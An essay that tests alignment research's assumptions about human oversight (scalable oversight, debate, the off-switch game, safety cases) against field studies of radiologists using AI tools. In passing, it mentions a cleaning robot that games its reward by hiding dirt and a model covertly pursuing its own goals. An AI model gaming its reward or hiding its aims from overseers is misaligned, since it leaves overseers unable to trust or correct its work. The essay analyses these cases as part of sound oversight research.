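# Interview studies of AI deployment and the assumptions of alignment research

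## What alignment research assumes about human oversight

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is a DeepMind research agenda on how people can create agents "that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". An agent here is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal.

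Radiologists, bank risk officers, safety drivers and software engineers build, approve, operate or supervise AI in their daily work. These practitioners work for deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to use, often without having built its underlying model. Researchers have interviewed practitioners and watched them work, and their studies describe human oversight in practice, meaning the work people do to prevent, notice and correct an AI system's errors. Alignment research makes its own assumptions about the human overseer, some argued for and some adopted for convenience, and these studies offer a way to check them.

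In alignment papers, a threat model states what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and what could prevent it. An evaluation tests a model or a whole system against a stated standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses both to address the risk that a hacker could use a model to attack critical infrastructure. The threat model lists the capabilities the hacker would need from the model, and evaluators turn those into test tasks with a score above which the danger becomes plausible. If the model scores lower, the developer can argue that it needs no special safeguards. A structured argument like this, with its evidence, is called a safety case. It relies on human oversight wherever it assumes that a person will notice a problem and step in.

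### Scalable oversight

The usual starting point is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its training would reward whatever a user would approve of after hours of close inspection. But, they wrote, "we don't have enough time to provide such oversight for every training example". The trainer instead relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can satisfy by hiding the dirt. They called the problem of making good use of limited human attention "scalable oversight".

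Later papers moved the emphasis from time to ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The definition in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) covers both time and ability, describing an overseer who has far fewer resources than the system and cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. For sufficiently powerful systems, Shah and colleagues therefore take an approach that "does not rely purely on human overseers".

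Researchers develop scalable oversight because they expect unaided human review to fail, so it is a mistake to criticize the field for relying on a tired person to approve what an AI does.

The proposed remedies use AI to help the person judge. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who won. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) recounts that if the number of debate rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, a limited judge can certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomially growing amount of memory. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments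 in which success rates fell in all four oversight games as the overseen system grew stronger.

"Scalable oversight" can mean overseeing systems more capable than the overseer or overseeing a very large number of outputs. Google DeepMind researchers now call the first "amplified oversight" to avoid confusion. The distinction matters to practitioners because their daily problem is often volume, on which the literature is sparse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output. Because laboratories do not publish everything they do, the lack of a documented case is weak evidence about whether they use these protocols, but better evidence that outsiders have few examples to learn from.

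### Five assumptions

Alignment papers still need a human somewhere in the set-up, if only to judge a debate or press a switch. Five assumptions about that human and the surrounding system recur:

1. The overseer pays attention and has enough time.
2. Verification, meaning finding out whether a particular output or action is correct, is possible and is easier than doing the task.
3. The overseer can intervene, and intervention costs little.
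4. The system that evaluators test matches the system that people use.
5. The danger comes mainly from the model's own goals.

Researchers assert the second assumption, with stated exceptions, and many build their programmes on the fifth. The first, third and fourth are mostly simplifications for getting an experiment or a proof started, as the researchers who use them often admit.

### Attention and time

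Bowman and colleagues wanted to study oversight of superhuman systems before any existed. They used a method called sandwiching, proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts only mark the result at the end. The researchers stipulate that both groups are "aligned" (the experts, for instance, will make a "good-faith effort" to oversee the system), so that the experiment isolates lack of knowledge from lack of effort.

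Their first experiment used answer keys in place of experts. Five recruits answered 100 specialised exam questions. Five others answered 100 reading questions, with five minutes for each question about a story that takes up to half an hour to read. The researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at its best, and people using the model scored 75%. The corresponding scores on the timed reading were 49%, 67% and 77%. The recruits earned nothing extra for correct answers, but the researchers report that all of them made a serious effort.

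Participants made a serious effort but still believed the model too readily. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80% when they could talk to the model. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Participants accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

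Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied the same tendency more directly at Google DeepMind. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences from AI answers were factually accurate, using 1,918 sentences with known labels. The workers were right 75.1% of the time on average, and an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least sure, people's majority verdicts were 71.3% correct and the AI's were 60.5% correct. The researchers then gave people an AI assistant for those hard cases. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict and confidence. When it displayed only search results and quoted evidence, they did not over-rely on it, and the combined human-AI system reached 91.3% accuracy over the whole set. The benefit faded as the workers gained practice, which suggests that one good interface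 may not be enough to fix automation bias.

Laboratory experiments assume an attentive overseer for convenience, and alignment researchers have themselves measured how this assumption fails. Oversight protocols still rely on it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), writing at the UK AI Security Institute, observe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the scalable oversight methods proposed so far count on one person to give "a clear and correct judgement" on each piece of a divided task. They think this assumption will often be false. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the standard ways of training models on human preferences also "depend on humans accurately judging model outputs".

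### Verification easier than doing

The second assumption Leike and colleagues stated is that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If that holds, people can train an agent to do things they cannot do themselves, just by judging its results. As an exception, they noted that a bare yes-or-no answer may be as hard to check as to produce, but they expected the assumption to hold once the system must also explain its answer.

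The idea that checking work is easier than producing it has spread well beyond alignment. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls it the working premise of several current methods for training models and choosing among their answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides evidence for it. Three models solved very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step, with human annotators deciding what was correct. Each model checked steps correctly more often than it had produced correct ones. That result concerns models as checkers, in a field where a step is either valid or not.

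Fact-checking, however, appears to cost more than writing a misleading article. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the two costs, using AI to write the articles and an AI agent to check them. The cheapest AI writers cost about a tenth of a US cent per article, while checking cost over 20 cents, more than 100 times as much. Even with more expensive writers, checking cost several times as much as writing. This does not strictly refute Leike and colleagues, because their claim is about producing *correct* work and these articles were misleading by design. But a reviewer does not know in advance whether an output is correct or misleading.

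Formal versions of the assumption have a further gap. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that the literature generally assumes the question lies within the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems whose answers a limited checker can certify with suitable help. The paper objects that an AI's advantage may come less from computation than from knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. Argument alone cannot certify such a fact if the judge has no way to observe it.

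Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about research itself. They describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and which people judge with systematic errors. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the next. Splitting such a task into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and they call it an open question whether this is so. The assumption has support in some domains, but alignment researchers are among those now disputing how widely it holds.

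### Cheap intervention

The clearest model of intervention is in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed, which yields U, or switch it off, which yields 0. A rational human switches it off exactly when U is negative.

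As an invented example, say the robot believes there is a 70% chance that its action's value to the human, U, is 10 and a 30% chance that it is −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 7, because the human permits the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. A robot that aims to benefit the human therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, because it is uncertain about U. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off when the human is rational, and is strictly better when the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

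Fallible humans change the sum. In the example, a human who makes the right call 80% of the time still makes waiting worth 4.4. Below about 54% the robot serves the human better by going ahead. The authors call the rational human a "strong assumption" and offer the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to wait as

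Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, E takes the average over the robot's belief, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term rewards a discerning human. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the override were random, like a lightning strike.

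The model thus allows for human error but leaves out the losses that waiting or stopping can cause. An approved action is worth the same U whether or not the robot waits, so the human's time and the delay don't reduce the payoff, and a halted system is worth 0 whatever it was doing. In the example with the rational human, waiting would stop being the best choice if it lowered the payoff by more than 6 units. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately kept the game "as simple as possible" to study the robot's incentives, and they did not claim that using a real stop button has no drawbacks. Amodei and colleagues had said in the same year that an agent may act too often, or too fast, for people to check each risky step.

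### The tested system and the used system

Alignment researchers recognized the gap between testing and use early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists "distributional shift", the problems that arise when a system operates in conditions unlike its training, and gives the example of office-cleaning habits that are dangerous on a factory floor. Nobody in the field asserts that test and use are identical, but the assumption enters through researchers' conceptual models. Bowkis and colleagues, for instance, treat AI development as a series of agents, each "released with a fixed capability profile". Deployed products also change between releases, when the same model is given new prompts, tools, data sources or filters.

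The simplification can hide gaps in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The six reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. It was also unclear to them whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. According to the model's documentation, DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models built before the next regular tests would stay below the corresponding danger level. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so better descriptions may exist inside the company.

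### Danger from the model's own goals

Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately causes harm. In misalignment, the AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". Mistakes are harms the system did not foresee, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and systems, with no single party at fault. Their plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI.

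This choice of scope is reasoned, but it depends on a very high threshold for harm, which is that it could significantly damage humanity. It also leads the field to focus more on overseers who watch for a system with an agenda, such as a model that hides its objectives, and less on those who watch for a system that is wrong.

The external reviewers challenged a basic premise of DeepMind's safety case, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. They found that it rested on an intuitive analogy rather than case studies or data, and they offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released bad code that sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. No one was hiding anything in either case. The examples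 are good evidence against the claim that ordinary checks stop large accidents, but weaker evidence against DeepMind's actual threshold. Knight Capital's loss falls short even of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

Some alignment research does not assume that AI systems will scheme against people. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents caused by badly specified objectives and poor training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research could go catastrophically wrong even without deliberate sabotage.

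### How errors escape

The assumptions about attention, verification and intervention meet in one piece of arithmetic. Call the share of outputs that a person examines the review rate, the share of examined errors that the person recognises the detection rate, and the share of recognised errors that someone puts right before they do harm the correction rate. Then

errors that escape = errors made × (1 − review rate × detection rate × correction rate).

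If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain an error and reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they see, reviewing every output and correcting every recognised error leaves 10 errors uncorrected. Reviewing 60% of the outputs and correcting 70% of the recognised errors leaves about 33.

These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace, but they show the limits of improving detection alone, which is mainly what scalable oversight does. In the second case, even perfect detection would let 29 errors through, because people check only six in ten outputs and fix only seven in ten of the errors they find.

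The formula treats the three rates as independent, which they probably are not. A reviewer with too much to read examines less of it and notices fewer of the errors in what they do examine. Even a diligent reviewer can be expected to miss errors, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where people do not look. The formula also leaves out wrong corrections. If reviewers in the second case spoil just 2% of the sound outputs they examine, they add about 11 errors.

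### Who studies deployment, and how

Review and correction rates depend on staffing, authority and deadlines, so researchers have to study them where people use AI. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much research does this. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts by keyword and checked the results with an OpenAI model, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about an eighth of the total. The model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories. Company papers clustered in alignment and in testing and evaluation, mostly before release. In a separate keyword search of the whole collection, only 4% of company papers and 6% of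 academic ones touched on high-risk areas of deployment such as medicine, finance or misinformation.

The count is decent evidence that these eleven institutions publish little about AI in use, but it cannot show that nobody studies the subject. The medical keywords were variants of "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss an abstract about radiologists. A paper about both alignment and deployment was counted in only one category. The method also excludes unpublished company monitoring and work from every other university, where a good part of the research on human oversight is done. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but counting papers does not test either explanation.

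Interviews and field observation can reveal what such counts and accuracy scores leave out. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher asks prepared questions and follows up on the answers, which can uncover obstacles nobody thought to measure. Observation also shows what people do but don't mention. Both methods are good for learning how a check works in practice, why people skip it and who has the authority to stop a system. They are poor at estimating how often errors get through, and people may overstate their own diligence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) used a related method, the workshop. Participants with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An accuracy score would have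 recorded the errors they missed, but not the strategy they used or how they felt about the task.

### Oversight as an organisation's task

Faas and colleagues build on earlier work that names four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to notice a problem, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can weaken, for example), and the motivation to do the job well. Alignment experiments typically assume the last two and focus on the overseer's knowledge.

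A wider framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread across an organisation, in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less frequent and less severe. The framework separates a task layer, where the AI and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor them. For example, an AI tool and a radiologist reading a head scan are in the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is in the oversight layer.

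Three kinds of oversight work at different speeds. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight examines aggregate behaviour and may lead to retraining, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. The aims of oversight also differ in difficulty. People may be expected to take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it to perform better than either human or machine could alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad design produces an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

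Their work responds in part to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and border control. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must either build in the oversight measures or specify them for the deployer to carry out, and the measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with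 possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 sets no review rate or minimum time per case, and it does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

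## Radiologists deciding whether to believe a diagnostic tool

By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Most of these tools advise a radiologist, who remains responsible for the diagnosis. But most studies test the algorithm alone, not how radiologists use it, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026).

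Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied that interaction unusually closely in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months in a large US teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. They followed 40 radiologists in three departments, one looking for lung cancer, one looking for breast cancer and one estimating the age of children's bones. They observed for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews, of which 12 were formal and 21 were short conversations during work or breaks. Many radiologists were teaching students as they worked, so they explained their reasoning aloud.

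### A second opinion without reasons

The hospital's three AI tools all used neural networks and gave results without explanations. In published tests, each had been about as accurate as radiologists.

The radiologist read the scan and reached a judgment before looking at the tool's result. For the two cancer tools, this order followed regulatory guidelines. The result was a mark on the image or, for bone age, a number. If it matched the radiologist's judgment, the radiologist soon finished the report, but if it differed, they had to decide whether to change the diagnosis, without knowing what the tool had responded to.

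In all three departments, the radiologists and the tools disagreed in most of the cases the researchers observed. The cancer tools sometimes did not mark a spot that worried the radiologist, but far more often they marked spots that the radiologist had not. "I have no idea what it's thinking," one breast radiologist said. Radiologists also disagree with colleagues, but they consult a colleague only when they are in doubt, and they can ask for reasons. The tools produced a result for every case, including the easy ones, and often left the radiologist less certain.

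### How lung radiologists tested the result

A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sections through the body. Lung radiologists search it for nodules, small white spots that may be cancer, among hundreds of white spots that are normal tissue or bone. They scroll quickly through slices five millimetres thick, then more slowly through one-millimetre slices. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule ends abruptly. Changing the contrast and checking old scans also help to tell them apart. One radiologist confidently called a three-millimetre nodule benign after seeing that it had been the same size five years earlier.

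When the tool marked something unexpected, the radiologists used the same techniques on the marked spot. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", the ways experts relate a tool's claim to their own knowledge. One radiologist examined three marked spots he had not picked out himself, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another quickly recognised two marked spots as bits of bone that can look like nodules.

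This work let the radiologists judge whether a nodule was there, which was what they needed to know, but it didn't show them why the tool had marked the spot. It added to a complete first reading, in a department already under pressure to go faster. They did it because the tool sometimes caught nodules they had overlooked, and one called it "mission-critical". When a technical fault blocked the results one afternoon, another radiologist set the case aside to wait for them, and reluctantly wrote the report when they did not come.

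### Why the other two departments did not

Breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, in under three minutes per case on average. Finding an abnormal patch on a mammogram is difficult, but they agonised more over whether the patch was malignant. That depends on its shape and edges, how it has changed over the years, and the patient's history and genes. The tool only outlined the suspect area. Often the radiologist had already seen that area and judged it harmless, so a second look produced no new evidence. They glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They also gave little weight to a missing mark, and one said she could not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked an area that concerned her.

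It can be hard to tell whether radiologists were right to disagree with the tool. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more imaging because of an area the tool had not marked. A colleague read the new images and judged the area benign, as the tool's result had implied. Heeding the tool might have spared the patient a visit, but nobody had long-term health records to confirm that the area was benign.

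For bone age, radiologists compare an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one reference image for each year of age. They considered this easy until the tool arrived. It filled in the draft report with ages such as 11 years 8 months, which are more precise than the textbook allows, and it roughly agreed with the radiologist in only about a third of cases. One radiologist put a boy between 8 and 9, while the tool's estimate was close to 10. She looked again at the X-ray and the textbook, the only evidence she had, saw nothing new and kept her answer. The hospital had not installed available software that could highlight the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to the tool's estimate.

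Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that these two departments either ignored the tool or accepted its results without much reflection, and that such use is close to automation, even if it nominally isn't. That description fits unreflective acceptance but fits dismissal poorly, because a radiologist who ignores the tool still makes the whole diagnosis. Nearly all the cases they recount are dismissals.

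They suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: how far the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. A CT scan, for example, has many slices to explore, while a bone-age case has only one X-ray. All three reasons are plausible, but the study cannot separate them, because it covers only three departments, each using a different tool on a different task, although attitudes to AI were similar in all three. The study also has no data on patients' outcomes, so it does not show that the lung radiologists' extra work led to better diagnoses.

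### When the answer key is an opinion

If checking each result is laborious, a hospital might prefer to test the tool thoroughly once and then trust it. Urbanside tried this too. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed 23 managers there, most of them practising radiologists, as they assessed five AI tools over 11 months. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews.

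The managers began with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Someone has to decide which cases are positive, and those decisions are the ground truth, the answers developers treat as correct when they train or test a tool. Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, one of the researchers, wrote in Smith School of Business' *With AI, It's Still a Buyer Beware World* that the AUC therefore measures a tool by its designers' own standards. It reveals little about how the tool compares with the people who would use it.

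All five tools had impressive published scores but disappointed in the hospital's own pilot studies. In the worst failure, a program meant to outline brain tumours visibly included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

Other results were harder to interpret because the hospital had to make its own answer key. For bone age, it averaged the opinions of two senior radiologists. For a tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, two specialists agreed on the labels, and the managers then reclassified enlarged hearts from abnormal to normal. For breast images, the key was mostly one radiologist's judgment, with biopsy results or a three-month follow-up where available. A poor score against such a key could mean that the tool was bad or that Urbanside's experts and the developers' experts read images differently, as some managers suspected with bone age.

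*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), by the same researchers, gives a sharper example. A breast cancer tool had made headlines by outperforming every expert in a test. The managers discovered that the test's answer key came from a panel of radiologists who had each looked at a single mammogram, the same input the tool received. In practice, radiologists use several kinds of image, earlier scans and the patient's history, and the best check on their diagnosis is a biopsy and the patient's later health. The managers decided to develop a new tool with better labels.

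Uncertain labels can distort a tool's score. Suppose, hypothetically, that experts label yes-or-no cases and are right 90% of the time. A perfect tool would score only 90%, because it would lose a point wherever the experts were wrong. A tool that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the experts', would score 86% (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). A tool that had learned to copy the experts, mistakes included, would score 100% and rank first, despite being right only 90% of the time.

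Biopsies would make a more reliable answer key, but most patients never have one, and those who do are mostly patients whose scans already looked suspicious. An answer key made only from biopsies would leave out the ordinary cases that make up most of a radiologist's work.

### Five years of accepted and rejected alarms

Hospital records can show how habits change over several years, which ten months of observation cannot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans from one large health system, read by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The health system introduced an FDA-cleared AI tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The period with AI includes 62,915 of the scans and 187 of the radiologists.

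This tool gives a yes-or-no result for each scan. A positive result moves the scan to the top of the queue and triggers an orange alert, with a preview image and a heat map of the suspicious area. The alert is meant to get urgent cases read sooner, but it nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. In effect, it served as a second opinion during the reading, rather than after it as at Urbanside.

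In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive flags. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in only 2–3% of the cases the tool had not flagged.

The fall could be good news if radiologists saw what happened to flagged patients and learned that the flags were more reliable than they had thought. It could also be automation bias, with radiologists checking less and deferring more. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues raise both possibilities and add that fear of liability may push radiologists to agree, since missing a clot that the software had flagged would be hard to defend. The mix of radiologists and hospitals also changed over the period.

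The records cannot distinguish between these explanations because they contain no independent diagnosis. The radiologist makes the final diagnosis with the tool's result on the screen. If the radiologist accepts a false flag, the record shows only that the radiologist and the tool agreed. Independent experts could test the explanations by rereading a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the tool's result. More false flags among the accepted ones in later years would point to automation bias, while fewer true flags among the rejected ones would point to learning.

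Repeat scans offer a little evidence about whether radiologists were right to reject the tool's flags. Among patients scanned again within 30 days of a rejection, radiologist and tool agreed on a negative result for 65% and a positive result for 31%. These percentages fit a group of only about 26 people, whose doctors had some reason to scan them again, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the tool came into use, but a harmful change in how radiologists handled flags might not show up in overall mortality. The tool flagged about 11% of scans, so a fall of 18 percentage points in rejections affects about 2% of all scans.

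Radiologists also varied widely around the average. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of positive flags to rejecting none, although some radiologists read very few flagged scans. Among the most sceptical (the 95th percentile), the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose back to about 50% by the fifth.

The software also logged whether radiologists moved the cursor over the alert's preview before signing the report. The radiologists who did this least often (for 8% of alerts) and those who did it most often (45%) both accepted about 81% of flags. The researchers suggest that the first group bypassed the tool while the second examined it closely. If so, a supervisor cannot tell from agreement rates alone which radiologists are checking.

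### How many alarms should a radiologist reject?

Whether rejecting 30% or 12% of the flags is closer to right depends on how many are false, which in turn depends on how common the disease is. Earlier research on AI for pulmonary embolism, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, gives a pooled sensitivity of 0.88, the share of scans with a clot that the tools flag, and a pooled specificity of 0.86, the share of scans without a clot that they leave unflagged. Assume that 10% of scans show a clot, close to the 10.2% that radiologists diagnosed. Then 1,000 scans would divide as follows:

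| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 126 | 214 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 774 | 786 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 88 of the 214 positive results (41%) would be correct, compared with 98.5% of the negative results. A radiologist who never made a mistake would reject the other 59% of positive results, and one who rejected only 12% would accept at least 100 false alarms. Radiologists in the study accepted 84% of positive results and 97% of negative ones, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpreted this gap as greater readiness to accept negatives. The table shows that a gap in this direction would appear even if radiologists trusted both kinds of result equally.

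The hospital's product was probably much better than these pooled figures. It flagged 10.7% of scans, compared with 21.4% in the table. Even if every flag had been false, its specificity would have been about 88%. Because its true accuracy is unknown, the right rejection rate is also unknown.

When a disease is rarer, a smaller share of the tool's flags is correct. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 1% of scans showed a clot, about 6% of flags would be correct. Cancer is uncommon among women who come for routine screening, so breast radiologists who dismiss most of a tool's marks may be responding sensibly to a tool that is usually wrong when it disagrees with them.

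### An experiment that found too little trust

If the fall in rejections was automation bias, radiologists came to give AI too much weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment in which radiologists gave it too little. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, drawn from a pool of 324 cases. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. Some radiologists read the same case under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget it.

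The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they shifted their own toward them, but on average their diagnoses did not improve. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their diagnoses, so the radiologists had useful knowledge to add. The AI's estimates helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain.

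To explain this, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, using the formula

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds).

"Own odds" are the odds of disease based on the radiologist's own evidence. "AI evidence" is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the disease were present than if it were absent, given what the radiologist has already seen. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. Automation bias means that b is larger than d, so the radiologist gives the AI too much weight. The model that best fitted the radiologists had b smaller than d, which the researchers call automation neglect.

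That error alone would only waste some of the AI's benefit. But the radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%, and the AI's estimate, taken alone, is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. Because the estimate mostly reflects a shadow the radiologist has already noticed, it should multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice reaches 12 to 1, or 92%. One who also halves the AI's weight (b = 0.5) reaches 6 to 1, or 86%, which is still overconfident despite the underweighting.

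The experiment had no certain answer key either. Its standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, which Agarwal and colleagues say is not ground truth. The findings held when they built the standard in several other ways, including one that kept only the clear-cut cases.

The two studies can both be right. The experiment gave radiologists probabilities for past patients and no chance to learn from outcomes over several years, while the hospital's radiologists used a yes-or-no alarm in their routine work. The hospital's radiologists may have started with too little trust and ended with too much, or with about the right amount. The experiment is stronger evidence that radiologists are bad at combining AI advice with their own judgment, because it controlled what they saw and judged them against a separate standard, but it cannot show how years of routine use affect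 them.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, argued for a similar separation of roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in the Radiological Society of North America's announcement (RSNA, 2025). The calculation weighs diagnostic accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. It does not account for the loss of a human check if the AI starts to fail on new equipment or new patients. Hospitals would then have to catch those failures by monitoring the tool as a whole.

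### Is checking easier than diagnosing?

Leike and colleagues expected that people could usually judge an outcome more easily than produce it. This was partly true in Urbanside's lung department. Inspecting one marked spot is easier than searching a whole scan for nodules, but to verify that an unmarked scan is clear, a radiologist has to search all of it, which is the original task. Judging whether a breast abnormality is malignant, or how old a hand looks, also meant repeating the diagnosis with the same evidence.

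These cases contradict the general assumption, but they do not contradict the exception Leike and colleagues made for bare yes-or-no answers. Urbanside's tools gave no explanations, so the field study cannot test whether explanations would make checking easier. The embolism tool's heat map showed where to look but not why, and the median radiologist moved the cursor over the preview for only about a third of alerts.

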